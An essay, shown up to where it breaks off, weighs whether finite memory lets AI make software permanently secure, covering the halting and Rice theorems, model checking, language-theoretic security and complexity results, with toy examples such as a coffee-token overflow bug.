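# Does finite computation make software security a solvable problem for advanced AI?

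## The claim that software can be made permanently secure

A software vulnerability is a condition in a computer system that lets someone break the system's security rules, for instance by reading another person's files. Developers have always dealt with vulnerabilities one at a time. Someone finds one, the developer writes a correction (a patch), and users install it. In 2026 AI models began to find vulnerabilities in large numbers, including in software that experts had examined for years, and several people close to the work started to argue that developers can eventually finish fixing them. Computer science seems to support this argument, because real computers have finite memory and a program can be in only finitely many configurations. A capable enough AI might check them all and fix every vulnerability for good.

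### Who makes the claim

Bobby Holley, the chief technology officer for the Firefox browser, wrote in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (21 April 2026) that "The defects are finite" and that developers can now hope to find them all. Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, had by then found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Holley wrote that browser makers had long considered zero vulnerabilities unrealistic, and had instead tried to make attacks so expensive that only the richest attackers could afford them. Attackers had the advantage because they needed only one flaw and could spend months of expert labour finding it. A model that makes every flaw cheap to find reduces that advantage.

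He expects an end to security flaws because engineers divide Firefox into modules so that humans can reason about whether each part is correct, which makes it "complex, but not arbitrarily complex". He adds that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw the model found.

Two weeks later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an audience of financial firms that "there's only so many bugs to find" and that "the depth doesn't go forever", as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities*. He attached two conditions. Companies would have to repair the known flaws within six to 12 months, which was his estimate of Anthropic's lead over Chinese developers, and they would have to rewrite their code with models like Mythos. At the same event he said that tens of thousands of vulnerabilities had already been found and only a small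 fraction had fixes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question*. In the reported remarks he gave no reason why the supply of bugs should run out, and Anthropic sells the models that would find the bugs and rewrite the code.

The boldest version of this claim comes from David Dalrymple (davidad), who said in *flexHEG*, a talk mostly about secure hardware, that in software "the defender just wins" once attacker and defender both reach the limit of their abilities. His method is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what it should for every input. AI would make such proofs easy to produce. His evidence is HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, which he says produced software free of exploitable bugs. His claim excludes supply-chain and physical attacks, and he considers secure hardware less clearly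 possible.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, plotted the project's bug fixes and found no decline. In *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026), he wrote, "We are not close", but warned that data from a single project is weak statistical evidence.

Holley extrapolates from experience with one browser, Amodei makes a forecast, and davidad points to a precedent. None of these three optimists appeals to finite memory. The finite-memory argument is attractive because, if it worked, it would be firmer than any of theirs. It would show that security must be solvable, whatever the software.

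### A coffee machine with 256 states

A small program is enough to explain the terms. A conference caterer gives each guest three coffee tokens, and a small coffee costs one token and a large coffee two. For each guest the program stores only the balance, in one byte of memory, which can hold whole numbers from 0 to 255. When the guest presses a button, the program checks that the balance is not zero, pours the coffee and subtracts the price.

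The program's *state* is the full contents of its memory and registers (the processor's own small storage slots) at one moment. Ignoring the registers, the state here is just the balance, so the *state space*, the set of all states the program could in principle be in, has 256 members. A *security policy* is the rules about what a system must never allow, and the caterer's policy is that no guest drinks more than three tokens' worth.

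The program breaks that policy. A guest who buys a large coffee has one token left. Because the balance is not zero, the machine pours a second large coffee and subtracts two tokens from one. The balance is stored in an unsigned byte, which cannot hold a negative number, so it wraps round to 255 and the guest can drink free for the rest of the conference. The *vulnerability* is that the program never checks whether the balance covers the price. Until the caterer learns of it, it is also a *zero-day*, a vulnerability unknown to the people who could fix it. The fix takes one line of code, but it protects only the machines on which somebody installs it.

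A *specification* is a precise statement of what a program should do, which the program can be checked against. The coffee machine's specification says that if the balance is at least the price, the machine pours the coffee and reduces the balance by the price; otherwise it pours nothing and leaves the balance alone. The faulty program violates this specification when a guest with one token orders a large coffee. The repaired program satisfies it in every state, which a person could confirm by hand because 256 states and two buttons make only 512 cases.

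Whether a flaw is a vulnerability depends on the owner's policy as well as the code. If the host announces that coffee is free, the same program in the same states no longer violates the policy. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) gives the realistic case of a server that answers address lookups from anyone on the internet. The server is working properly if its owner meant it for the public, and is vulnerable if the owner meant it for one office. Policies also change, and owners leave much of them unwritten.

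### Finite states, finite defects, finite kinds

People in this debate use "finite" to describe a machine's states, a given program's defects, and the kinds of defect that exist. These three senses are only loosely related.

A program with finite memory has finitely many possible states, but we can infer very little about its defects from that. The faulty coffee program and the repaired one have the same 256 possible states, though the first has a defect and the second has none. One defect can also lead to many bad states. Once the balance has wrapped round to 255, a guest can buy small coffees one at a time and bring it through every value down to 4. The missing comparison therefore makes 252 forbidden states reachable, and adding it makes them all unreachable.

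For this reason Spring treats a vulnerability as a set of states that violate the policy in an equivalent way. A finite state space has finitely many subsets, so the number of vulnerabilities is limited. For a program with one byte of memory the limit is 2^256, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, which is too large to be useful for budgeting repairs.

Holley and Amodei mean the number of defects in actual programs. For a fixed version of a program, that number is surely finite if defects are counted by repairs, because the text has a limited number of places to change. But the total depends heavily on how defects are counted. Mozilla reported fixing 271 vulnerabilities in a single release, while SecurityWeek, in *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities*, counted a little over 40 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) for that release, only three of them credited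 to Claude.

Holley expects no entirely new kinds of defect to appear, and he may be right, but a few kinds can still account for any number of defects. In *Vulnerability Abundance*, Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026) illustrate this with a deliberately flawed 622-line program they wrote. It starts with eleven defects, and on each run it writes a new module containing five more, all of familiar kinds. After k runs there are 11 + 5k defects, so the total has no upper limit.

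They present this as a proof that vulnerabilities are infinite, but the endless flaws come from endless new code, so the proof doesn't apply to a browser of fixed size. They also consider the objection that a real computer's counter runs out, which would cap the total at about 10.7 billion. Their main reply is that the proof concerns an idealised machine with no such cap. They add that 10.7 billion is inexhaustible for every operational purpose anyway. Optimists need to answer this second point, because a finite total can still be far too large to work through.

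Kinds of defect do matter to defenders in one respect, because a tool or programming language that rules out a kind eliminates every defect of that kind at once. Mozilla has adopted the language Rust partly for this reason. But Mozilla says that Rust prevents only certain kinds of defect, though very common ones, and that it cannot stop everything to rewrite decades of older C++ code.

### Sparse or dense

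The argument about the supply of vulnerabilities is older than the AI models. In 2014 the US government was debating what to do with the zero-days its agencies discovered. The National Security Agency could tell the vendor about a flaw, which would protect everyone, or keep it secret and use it for espionage and attack. *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* (Schneier, 2014) argues that the answer "hinges on how vulnerabilities are distributed in software". If they are sparse, every repair deprives criminals and rival states of a flaw they could use. If they are plentiful, Americans and the Chinese will mostly find different flaws, so disclosing one gives up a weapon and protects hardly anybody.

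Schneier thought software vulnerabilities were plentiful but that some were much easier to find than others, so different people tend to find the same ones. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, went unnoticed for two years, and then two researchers found it independently within two days of each other. He concluded that the government should disclose and fix almost every vulnerability it found.

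Dan Geer, a security specialist at the investment firm In-Q-Tel, took up Schneier's question that August in *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik* (2014), his keynote at the Black Hat security conference. He argued that removing one vulnerability is a real improvement if there are six but has no detectable value if there are six thousand. His mailing-list post *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet* (Geer, 2014) reproduces the passage. Geer believed there were few enough vulnerabilities for the United States to buy them all. He proposed that it offer ten times any competing bid and publish every flaw it bought. He expected the high prices to attract more people to look for flaws, and publication to make other countries' stockpiles worthless.

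He thought the plan would succeed even if vulnerabilities were "merely numerous", but that if they were dense it would only raise costs for software companies and taxpayers. His one reservation, which looks more important now, was that machines were already writing large web applications, with flaws, and he could not tell how that would affect his analysis.

Unlike today's optimists, Spring concluded that any useful piece of modern software will always contain more undiscovered vulnerabilities. He starts from Turing machines (idealised computers with unlimited memory), and his argument leads him to recommend patching quickly and building resilient systems over searching for the last flaw.

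Mythos reopened the dispute when it found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong security reputation. Some commentators took this as a sign that the supply of flaws never ends. MTS's *Cybersecurity after Mythos*, a newsletter article from June 2026, argues that an endless supply should have yielded a thousand such flaws, and that finding only one suggests each further flaw is harder to find than the last. This is a reasonable reply but a poor basis for estimating how many flaws remain, because the number a model finds depends on the model as well as the software.

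Schneier has become more hopeful. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, assuming they can write patches and get them to users quickly. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier (2026) expected the defence to win "eventually, probably". He thought phones and browsers were well placed, but that cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems would probably lag.

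Governments still face a version of the 2014 choice. If the supply of vulnerabilities can run out, an intensive search is worth funding now, while defenders have the better models. If it cannot, the money does more good in faster patching and in systems that keep working after a break-in. WeLiveSecurity (2026) reports that the United States has begun to organise the search through Gold Eagle, a clearing house that coordinates the discovery and repair of vulnerabilities.

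### The argument in five steps

The inference from "this machine has finitely many states" to "AI can make its software permanently secure" requires five separate claims to be true.

1. The question has an answer. Some procedure must exist that always finishes and correctly settles, for every program on the machine, whether that program can violate its policy. Computer scientists call such a question *decidable*. For the coffee machine the procedure is to try both buttons in every state. Spring disputes this step for computers with a network connection.

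2. Someone can reach the answer at a feasible cost. One byte of memory gives 256 states, two bytes give 65,536, and each further byte multiplies the number by 256 again. AI bears mainly on this step. No model can make an undecidable question decidable, but a model might find a much shorter route to an answer than trying every state.

3. The answer concerns the right property. The repaired coffee program meets its specification perfectly, and a guest can still drink on a colleague's tokens, because the specification has no line about who is pressing the button.

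4. The model matches the software and hardware underneath. The check by hand assumed that the balance changes only when the program changes it. If a fault in the memory chip flips the top bit of a balance of 2, the balance becomes 130, and the program is not at fault. Davidad's reservation about hardware belongs here.

5. The result lasts. Software changes, and so do the systems around it. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models the undiscovered vulnerabilities in a system as a pool of size U that changes at the rate dU/dt = η − d − χ. Here η is the rate at which new flaws enter, d is the rate of discovery, and χ is the rate at which flaws disappear for other reasons, such as the retirement of old code. If η is zero, discovery eventually empties the pool. If new code, upgrades and configuration mistakes keep η above zero, the pool can persist. In the model d grows in proportion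 to U, so with steady rates, and ignoring χ, a tenfold faster search leaves a tenth as many hidden flaws but never none. Amodei's answer is that AI will write new code that is secure by design, which would push η towards zero. Holley is warier on this point: in a footnote to his post he says that AI-written codebases may outgrow human comprehension, and that their bugs could then multiply as fast as the ability to find them, or faster.

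## Why finite memory makes security questions decidable

Spring's case against the optimists rests on the halting theorem and Rice's theorem, which are both correct and concern programs with unlimited memory. If they also apply to a phone or a laptop, some security questions are undecidable, and the argument from finite memory fails at its first step.

### The halting theorem

No procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. This result, the halting theorem, goes back to work by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in 1936. It concerns programs that run on a Turing machine, whose memory is an unlimited tape.

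To prove this, suppose we had such a procedure, H, which always finishes and answers either "stops" or "runs forever". We could then write a program G that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out what that program does when given its own text as input, and does the opposite. If H answers "stops", G loops forever. If H answers "runs forever", G stops. When G is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H answers about it, so H is wrong about G and cannot be the procedure we supposed.

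*Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, the written version of a conference talk, concludes that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it ever reaches a given state. This result matters more for security than the undecidability of halting, from which it follows. If such a procedure existed, we could use it to decide whether any program halts by choosing "stopped" as the state.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about every program, but it doesn't prevent us from proving that a particular program stops or never reaches a bad state. A few programs do resist proof. The same article describes one that works through every consequence of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, and stops only if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the program runs forever, but the axioms cannot prove that it does. Stefan O'Rear built a version with 1,919 control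 states, about as complex as a Python program of one or two hundred lines. Even this version needs unlimited memory to keep running, so on a laptop it would eventually run out.

### Rice's theorem and tools that answer "don't know"

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result from stopping to any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has that property.

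Rice's theorem covers the property "the output is always the square of the input." If a procedure could check any program for this property, it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. To find out whether a program M stops on input x, we would write a new program that runs M on x, discards the result, and then squares whatever number it was given. The new program squares numbers if M stops and outputs nothing if M doesn't, so checking it would tell us whether M stops. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its length. It also doesn't cover whether a program stops within a thousand steps on a given input, because we can run it for a thousand steps to find out.

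In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato define a verifier as a program that always finishes and that, given a program and a claim about it, answers "true" or "don't know". A sound verifier never answers "true" to a false claim, and a precise one also answers "true" to every true claim. They prove that, under two mild conditions, a sound verifier for claims about input-output behaviour can be precise only if the claims are trivial, each holding for all programs or for none.

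Any useful sound tool must therefore sometimes return "don't know" for a true claim. For security, this is more an inconvenience than a barrier, because a developer can rewrite the program more plainly until the tool returns "true", and the guarantee is then as good as any other. Cousot and colleagues also show that no sound verifier for non-trivial claims is the best one, because each misses some true claim and can be improved by adding that claim to a list of known truths.

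Finding a true claim can be harder than checking one. We can check the claim "this program stops within 500 steps on input 0" by running the program for 500 steps. But a tool that found a step limit that works for every program, or reported that there was none, would solve the halting problem. If there are only finitely many claims to choose from, the tool can find a true one, or report that there is none, by checking them all.

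### A machine with three bits

All of these proofs need unlimited memory. A closed machine (one that takes no input) with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states, and each state determines the next. If the machine is still running after 2^n steps, it has been through 2^n + 1 states, counting the starting state, so some state must have occurred twice. From the repeated state it will do what it did the first time, so it will loop forever. Marvin Minsky made this argument in 1967, though he warned that the numbers are so large that finiteness alone may not mean much.

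For example, a simple traffic light controller has three bits, one each for the north-south, east-west and pedestrian lights, so 100 means that only the north-south light is green. The security policy is that no two lights are ever green together, which forbids 110, 101, 011 and 111. The controller starts at 000, with every light red, then cycles through 100, 010 and 001.

With three bits we never need to watch for more than eight steps, and here a state repeats after four. None of the four states the controller visits is forbidden, so it will never break the policy, however long it runs.

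Turing's argument fails here because a procedure that checks n-bit machines needs more than n bits of memory itself. It has to store the state of the machine it is checking and some record of its progress. G contains that procedure, so G is too big to be an n-bit machine. The procedure can therefore give a wrong answer about G, or give no answer, and still be right about every n-bit machine.

### Programs that read input

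Almost all software takes input, so its next state depends on that input as well as its current state. Suppose the council adds a pedestrian button, and the programmer makes each press turn on the pedestrian light. If nobody presses it, the lights change as before.

To check the new program, we search its reachable states, allowing every possible input at each step. From 000, the program goes to 100 without a press and to 001 with one. From 100, it goes to 010 without a press, but a press takes it to the forbidden state 101 because the programmer forgot to turn the traffic light off. The search has found the flaw and the inputs that trigger it, which are no press on the first step and a press on the second.

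In the repaired program, a press turns the pedestrian light on and both traffic lights off, so it always leads to 001. The search now finds only 000, 100, 001 and 010. Four states with two possible inputs each make eight cases to check, which cover every possible sequence of presses, including endless ones.

The general procedure likewise starts with a set containing only the initial state, adds every state that any input can lead to from a state in the set, and repeats until a round adds nothing. Every round but the last adds at least one state, so the search finishes within 2^n rounds. Engineers call this kind of automatic exploration *model checking* and have had practical tools for it since the 1980s. If a program also depends on random numbers or the timing of other programs, we treat those as further inputs.

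Some policies do more than list forbidden states. Model checkers can also handle rules about order, such as a rule that the pedestrian light must come on at some point after someone presses the button. A confidentiality rule compares two runs, because it requires that what one user sees not depend on another user's secret. We can check it by treating two copies of an n-bit machine as a single machine with 2n bits and searching that machine's states.

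A search over every possible input includes the correct password, so it will always report that a stranger can log in by guessing it. The policy therefore has to limit the chance of a successful guess. With a finite machine and a fixed number of guesses, a procedure can compute that chance too.

A browser maker mostly wants to know whether any script on a web page can read another site's data. For that question, a script is just more input to the browser, so the search covers all scripts at once without deciding which are malicious. Deciding that is impossible in general if scripts have unlimited memory, because scripts are programs and the halting problem applies to them.

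### Is a network connection an infinite tape?

Spring accepts that an isolated computer is a finite-state machine, and his argument for that case depends on the size of the search. But he argues that any program with a network connection or a person at a keyboard "effectively has an infinite tape". Bandwidth limits how fast the program can use the tape, but not how long the tape is. He concludes that a Turing machine is the best model of a connected program, so his theoretical result applies: no algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine, input and state, whether the state is secure.

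Endless input gives a program with finite memory no new states, so whether some input can bring it to a forbidden state remains decidable. Pedestrians can press a crossing button forever, but a controller with three bits of memory still has only eight states. A Turing machine is more powerful because it can go back to anything it has written, however much that is, whereas a program reading from a network receives each symbol once and keeps only what fits in its memory. This holds whoever sends the input, because a person, a supercomputer or an attacker can only send symbols, and an exhaustive search tries every symbol in every reachable state.

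In the same paper, Spring mistakenly treats "undecidable" as meaning "uncountable", and reasons that uncountably many vulnerabilities would mean there are always more. This makes the theory look bleaker than it is. A set is countable if we can number its members, and every set of programs is countable because a program is a finite text. The set of programs that eventually stop is undecidable, yet a procedure can list its members by running all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and printing each one when it stops. No procedure can do the same for the programs that never stop.

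### When storage elsewhere matters

Spring's remark about "indefinite reads and writes" points towards a better version of his objection. A program can send data to a remote server and fetch it back later, and then the network does serve as extra memory.

Suppose the caterer's coffee machine stores guests' purchases on a remote server with room for any number of records. If the server may send back anything, whether a guest can get free coffee is a question about the machine alone, so the finite search answers it. The answer is yes, because the server can report a false balance. If the server always returns exactly what it received, the question is about the machine and the server together, and their joint memory has no limit.

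Spring's conclusion holds for joint systems of this kind. *Reachability problems for communicating finite state machines* recounts Brand and Zafiropulo's proof that no general procedure can check finite machines that exchange messages through unbounded queues. According to *Bounded Reachability Problems are Decidable in FIFO Machines* (2021), one machine with one queue is enough to imitate a Turing machine. The machine keeps the whole tape in the queue. To change one symbol, it reads every message off the front and writes it back at the end, altering only the part it needs to.

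However, reachability becomes decidable again if we cap the number of messages a queue can hold, and real queues have caps. It also becomes decidable if the queue is unreliable. *Unreliability in Practical Subclasses of Communicating Systems* (2025) sketches proofs for queues that lose, reorder or corrupt messages. If any message can turn into any other, for example, the messages' contents carry no information and only their number matters.

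Security engineers usually assume an attacker who can tamper with the network, and under that assumption it is right to run the finite search on the program alone. Unbounded storage matters when a policy depends on a remote system behaving honestly, or when it covers several systems, such as a rule that two banks' ledgers must always agree.

### The case for simpler input formats

Joint behaviour also worries the researchers in language-theoretic security, or LangSec. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, founded the approach on the idea that the valid inputs to a program form a language, and that the code which reads them (the parser) has to recognise exactly that language. Some languages need more powerful machines than others. Linguists and computer scientists rank them in the Chomsky hierarchy, from the simplest to the most complex:

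| Class of format | What a parser needs | Example | Can a procedure always tell whether two formats are the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Fixed memory | Fixed-length network packets | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | Fixed memory and a stack | JSON, a common data format | Yes |
| Nondeterministic context-free | A stack, and the ability to pursue several readings at once | Texts that read the same backwards | No |
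| Context-sensitive | Memory in proportion to the input | Formats with length fields of any size | No |
| Turing-recognisable | Unlimited memory | HTML5 combined with CSS | No, and even validity may be undecidable |

A stack is a list of unlimited length in which a parser can reach only the top item. It lets the parser match brackets nested to any depth, which a parser with fixed memory cannot do.

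Deterministic context-free languages are more expressive than finite state machines, but Spring, who relies on this work, calls them "even less expressive than finite state machines". He says that connected programs could have composable security properties only if their interfaces were deterministic context-free. His mistake obscures an easy reply. A parser with n bits of memory that reads its input once accepts a regular language, whatever format its author had in mind, and every regular language is also deterministic context-free. Every real parser of this sort is therefore in the class that Spring considers safe. We can compare two of them by feeding both the same input and searching their joint states for a disagreement.

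The same reply limits LangSec's own claims. Sassaman and colleagues classify most network protocols as at least context-sensitive because they contain length fields. But a 16-bit length field has only 65,536 possible values, so the format has finitely many valid messages and is, strictly speaking, regular. Sassaman and colleagues also argue that no "80/20" engineering approximation is possible when a format is undecidable. But a parser can take the same approach as Cousot and colleagues' verifiers and reject everything it can't quickly establish as valid. LangSec similarly advises developers to define the small, simple part of the database query language that their application needs and refuse the rest.

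LangSec still offers good engineering advice. Sassaman and colleagues recommend that designers make each format as simple as its job allows, and that every component that reads a format read it identically. Simple formats need only small parsers, which people and tools can check with reasonable effort. There is also strong evidence that mismatched parsers cause harm. Kaminsky, Patterson and Sassaman found that different programs read different website names from the same security certificate, which could let an attacker pose as another site. At the 2026 LangSec workshop, Applegate and Kellas reported 14 discrepancies between the three Python modules that interpret its "pickle" format, which people often use to store machine-learning models. Four of these could let a malicious file past the scanners that model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face use.

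Some developers now generate both a parser and a proof of its correctness from a format's definition. Microsoft uses such parsers in the Windows Virtual Switch, and Spring credits them with eliminating many classes of implementation flaw there. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) also writes the access policy into the format, so any message that parses is an authorised request. Hugo O'Connor's *CBCL* (2026) applies LangSec to messages between AI agents. Agents can extend the language as they go, but every extension must stay deterministic context-free, and O'Connor checked the safety rules for extensions in the proof assistant Lean.

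A correct parser only keeps out invalid input. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues concede in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* that it "lacks the magical power to make the system unexploitable", because the code behind it can still mishandle a valid message. Few developers have adopted LangSec's tools. Spring suspects the reason is economic, since software companies gain more from releasing early than from releasing secure code.

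## How large the finite problem is

A procedure that checks every state of a finite machine always finishes, but for a real machine it may take longer than anyone can wait. The second step of the argument from finite memory works only if the check is feasible, which depends first on the number of states.

### The state count of a phone

Spring calculates how many different contents a program's memory can have on a mid-range phone from 2020. The phone had 4 gigabytes of memory, and he assumes one program can use 3.5 of them. Each byte holds one of 256 values, so there are 256^3,500,000,000 possibilities, or about 10^8,428,839,878. Printed at 3,000 digits a page, that number would fill 2.8 million pages.

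A 256-bit encryption key has about 10^77 possible values, which cryptographers consider far too many to try. Spring puts the practical limit for an exhaustive check at about 14 bytes of memory. A data centre that checked a billion billion states every second would finish a program with eight bytes of memory in 18 seconds, but one with 14 bytes would take 165 million years. Faster hardware helps little, because a machine a trillion times faster could handle only five more bytes in the same time.

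These figures count possible states, and a program may reach far fewer. The repaired coffee machine has 256 possible states but reaches only four, the balances 3, 2, 1 and 0. Input, however, makes the reachable states numerous too. A program that loads a one-megabyte photograph can hold any of 256^1,000,000 photographs, most of them visual noise, and an attacker may send any of them.

Spring also considers an analyst who can replace every kilobyte of memory with a single true-or-false statement about it. This leaves about 3.4 million statements, which have 10^1,028,912 combinations of true and false, and he concludes that the improvement makes no practical difference. This is too pessimistic, because if the pieces are independent, as he supposes, the analyst can check each statement separately, which takes 3.4 million checks. The analyst has to consider combinations only if the pieces affect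 one another. The difficulty of the analysis therefore depends much more on how much the parts of a program interact than on how much memory it has.

### Encryption needs infeasible searches

A finite search can still be impractical. A computer that tried all 2^256 possible values of a 256-bit key would find the right one, yet such keys still keep secrets.

An electronic safe shows the link to software security. Its program stores a short message and an encrypted copy of it. The program reads a 256-bit key from the user, encrypts the message with that key, and opens the door if the result matches the stored copy. The program has a finite number of states, and whether the door can open depends on whether it can reach a certain state.

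Suppose we had a tool that quickly answered every question of this kind. We could ask whether any key that starts with 0 opens the door. If one does, we write down 0, and otherwise 1. We then ask about the second bit, keeping the first fixed, and after 256 questions we have a working key. A tool that could quickly check every short program for bad states would therefore break the encryption that protects bank transfers and software updates.

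Secure software depends on some finite searches remaining infeasible. A verifier can still handle a program that uses a cipher by assuming the cipher is sound and checking everything else. But the argument that everything else can be checked has to rest on some feature of ordinary programs other than finiteness, because breaking the cipher is also a finite problem.

### Predicting a program without running it

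Ron Pressler, a software engineer, explains in *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* why no method, however clever, can always skip the search and still determine what a program will do.

Take the question of whether a program stops on a given input within 1,000 steps. We can answer it by running the program for 1,000 steps. Suppose some procedure always answered sooner, within 998 steps. We could then write a program that applies the procedure to the program's own text and does the opposite. If the procedure answers "it stops in time", the program idles for another 1,000 steps. If the procedure answers "it doesn't", the program stops on the next step, the 999th. The procedure is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist. (Pressler's sketch ignores the extra steps that one program needs to run another.)

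This result, called bounded halting, is the finite version of the halting theorem. Pressler also argues that studying a program on some inputs cannot in general save time on the others. This argument is his own, as he found no published version. He also points out that a fast general verifier could quickly solve any puzzle that brute force can solve. We would write a slow brute-force program for the puzzle and ask the verifier what the program will answer.

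Like the halting theorem, the result rules out only a single method that works for every program. Individual programs can still be easy to analyze, such as one that counts to a trillion and then stops.

The other limit concerns memory. Its proof, like Turing's, fails for machines with a fixed number of bits, because the program it builds has to contain the procedure. Pressler nevertheless applies the bound to finite-state machines, treating the number of states as the minimum time the procedure needs. This is fair for a machine written out state by state, since just reading the description takes that long. Nobody has proved it for a short program with a vast number of states. The evidence for that case comes from a different part of complexity theory and rests on an unproved assumption.

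### Short programs with enormous state spaces

Model checkers take time proportional to the number of states, multiplied by a factor that depends on the property they are checking. For a common way of writing properties, the time grows as |S| × 2^|φ|, where |S| is the number of states and |φ| is the length of the property. Properties are usually short, so people in the field often say that model checking takes time linear in the number of states.

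Even when checking time grows only linearly with the number of states, a short program can have an immense number of them. *A Parametric Analysis of the State-Explosion Problem in Model Checking* (Demri, Laroussinie and Schnoebelen, 2005) describes this as the main obstacle to model checking in practice. A traffic controller with four states is trivial to check. A description of 100 such controllers lists only 400 states, but together the controllers can be in 4^100 combinations of states, about 10^60.

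A checker might avoid expanding the description and work on the short text directly. To say how hard that is, computer scientists sort problems by the resources they need:

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the input's length, such as n^2 or n^3.
- NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. A sudoku of any size is an example.
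- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows as a fixed power of the input's length, however long it takes.

Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Checking a compactly written finite-state program is PSPACE-complete, which means it is in PSPACE and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in PSPACE.

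Pressler illustrates this with a loop-free program of seven one-line functions and six true-or-false variables, a to f. Each function except the last calls the next one twice, once with a new variable set to true and once with it set to false. These six functions alternate between returning true only if both results are true and returning true if at least one is. The last function computes ((a and b) or c) and not d and (e or f).

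We can read the program as a game between two players who take turns. The first sets a, c and e and wants the last line to be false. The second sets b, d and f and wants it to be true. The program returns true if the second player can always win. As written, it may evaluate the last line up to 64 times, and a version with 100 variables could need 10^30 evaluations. But a person can solve this one at a glance, because the first player wins by setting a and c to false, whatever the second player does. Most people expect that no such shortcut works for every game of this type, because deciding who wins them is PSPACE-complete.

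In *The Complexity of Temporal Logic Model Checking*, Schnoebelen (2003) reports that structures with a short description "are not simpler for model checking purposes than arbitrary" ones. He calls this an empirical fact as well as a theoretical one, in a passage that Pressler quotes. He had raised the possibility that real programs would be easier to check because their short descriptions make them special. A table that gives the next state for every state of a 32-bit machine takes up about 17 gigabytes, so only a tiny fraction of such tables can come from a program a few kilobytes long, and those few might have been unusually simple.

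Studying the program in advance doesn't remove the worst case either. Some tools process a model once and then reuse the result to answer many questions about it. Ferrara, Liberatore and Schaerf (2010), in *On the size of data structures used in symbolic model checking*, proved that answering those questions stays just as hard if the stored result has to be of reasonable size. In the worst case, an AI that spent a year studying a browser's code and took good notes would face the same limit.

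### Dividing the program into modules

Engineers divide large systems into parts, which raises the question of whether checking can be divided too. Demri and colleagues studied systems made of k components with about n states each. The obvious method examines every combination of states and takes around n^k steps. They looked for a method whose number of steps might rise steeply with the number of components but only gently with their size, such as 2^k × n^2. For ten components of 1,000 states each, the obvious method would take about 10^30 steps, while one that takes 2^k × n^2 steps would need about a billion.

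They found that such a method very probably doesn't exist for any of the problems they considered, including the simple question of whether the system can reach a given state. One reason is that k small machines moving in step can simulate a general computer with about k cells of memory, so their joint behaviour can be as complex as a program's.

Pressler sums this up as "Correctness does not decompose", which is stronger than the theorem. Demri and colleagues allow components to interact in any way, whereas an engineer can choose components that interact very little. Their result means that dividing a program into modules doesn't guarantee easier verification, but well-designed modules may still help.

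### Are these problems really hard?

Most of the hardness results above are conditional. Demri and colleagues say in a footnote that an unconditional proof of their result would also prove that P and PSPACE differ, so they show only that their problems are as hard as others that experts believe are hard.

As of December 2026, nobody has proved that any two of P, NP and PSPACE are different. GeekRadar's *AI agents are tackling P versus NP* (2026) describes Open Goat, a public project in which AI agents work on the P versus NP question and earn credit for disproving one another's ideas. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved a related statement, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns calculations that use only addition and multiplication. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson puts his confidence that P and NP differ at 96%. He had recently lowered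 it from 97% to 95%, then raised it because of the VP result.

A result about satisfiability, or SAT, lowered it. A SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Trying every choice for n variables takes 2^n attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that the worst-case running time must grow exponentially, even for a simple form called 3-SAT. In late October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic each found an algorithm that refutes it. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains the result for general readers. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than the number of variables, and the proof has been checked in Lean.

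The new method has no practical use yet, though it is a reason to hold conjectures about hardness a little less firmly. An optimist about software security might also take it as a sign that AI will find shortcuts where experts expected none. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated how large a formula must be before OpenAI's algorithm does better than trying every choice. The version in the main text does an exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. A better version in an appendix starts to beat exhaustive search at 2^131,071 variables, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store a formula of that size.

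A proof that P equals NP would matter more, though it would threaten encryption only if it led to an algorithm fast enough to run. Such an algorithm would make it much easier for defenders to find flaws in software, but it would also break most modern encryption. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, warn that everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets is at risk if AI solves the P versus NP problem, but a proof that P and NP differ would threaten nobody's encryption.

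### Ten lines that nobody can verify

Even short programs can be hard to verify, although complexity theory describes how difficulty grows and so can seem to matter only for giant programs. Pressler's best example is about ten lines long. The program takes an even number and looks for two primes that add up to it. It returns one of the primes if it finds them and crashes if it doesn't. Every loop counts down to a fixed limit, so the program always finishes.

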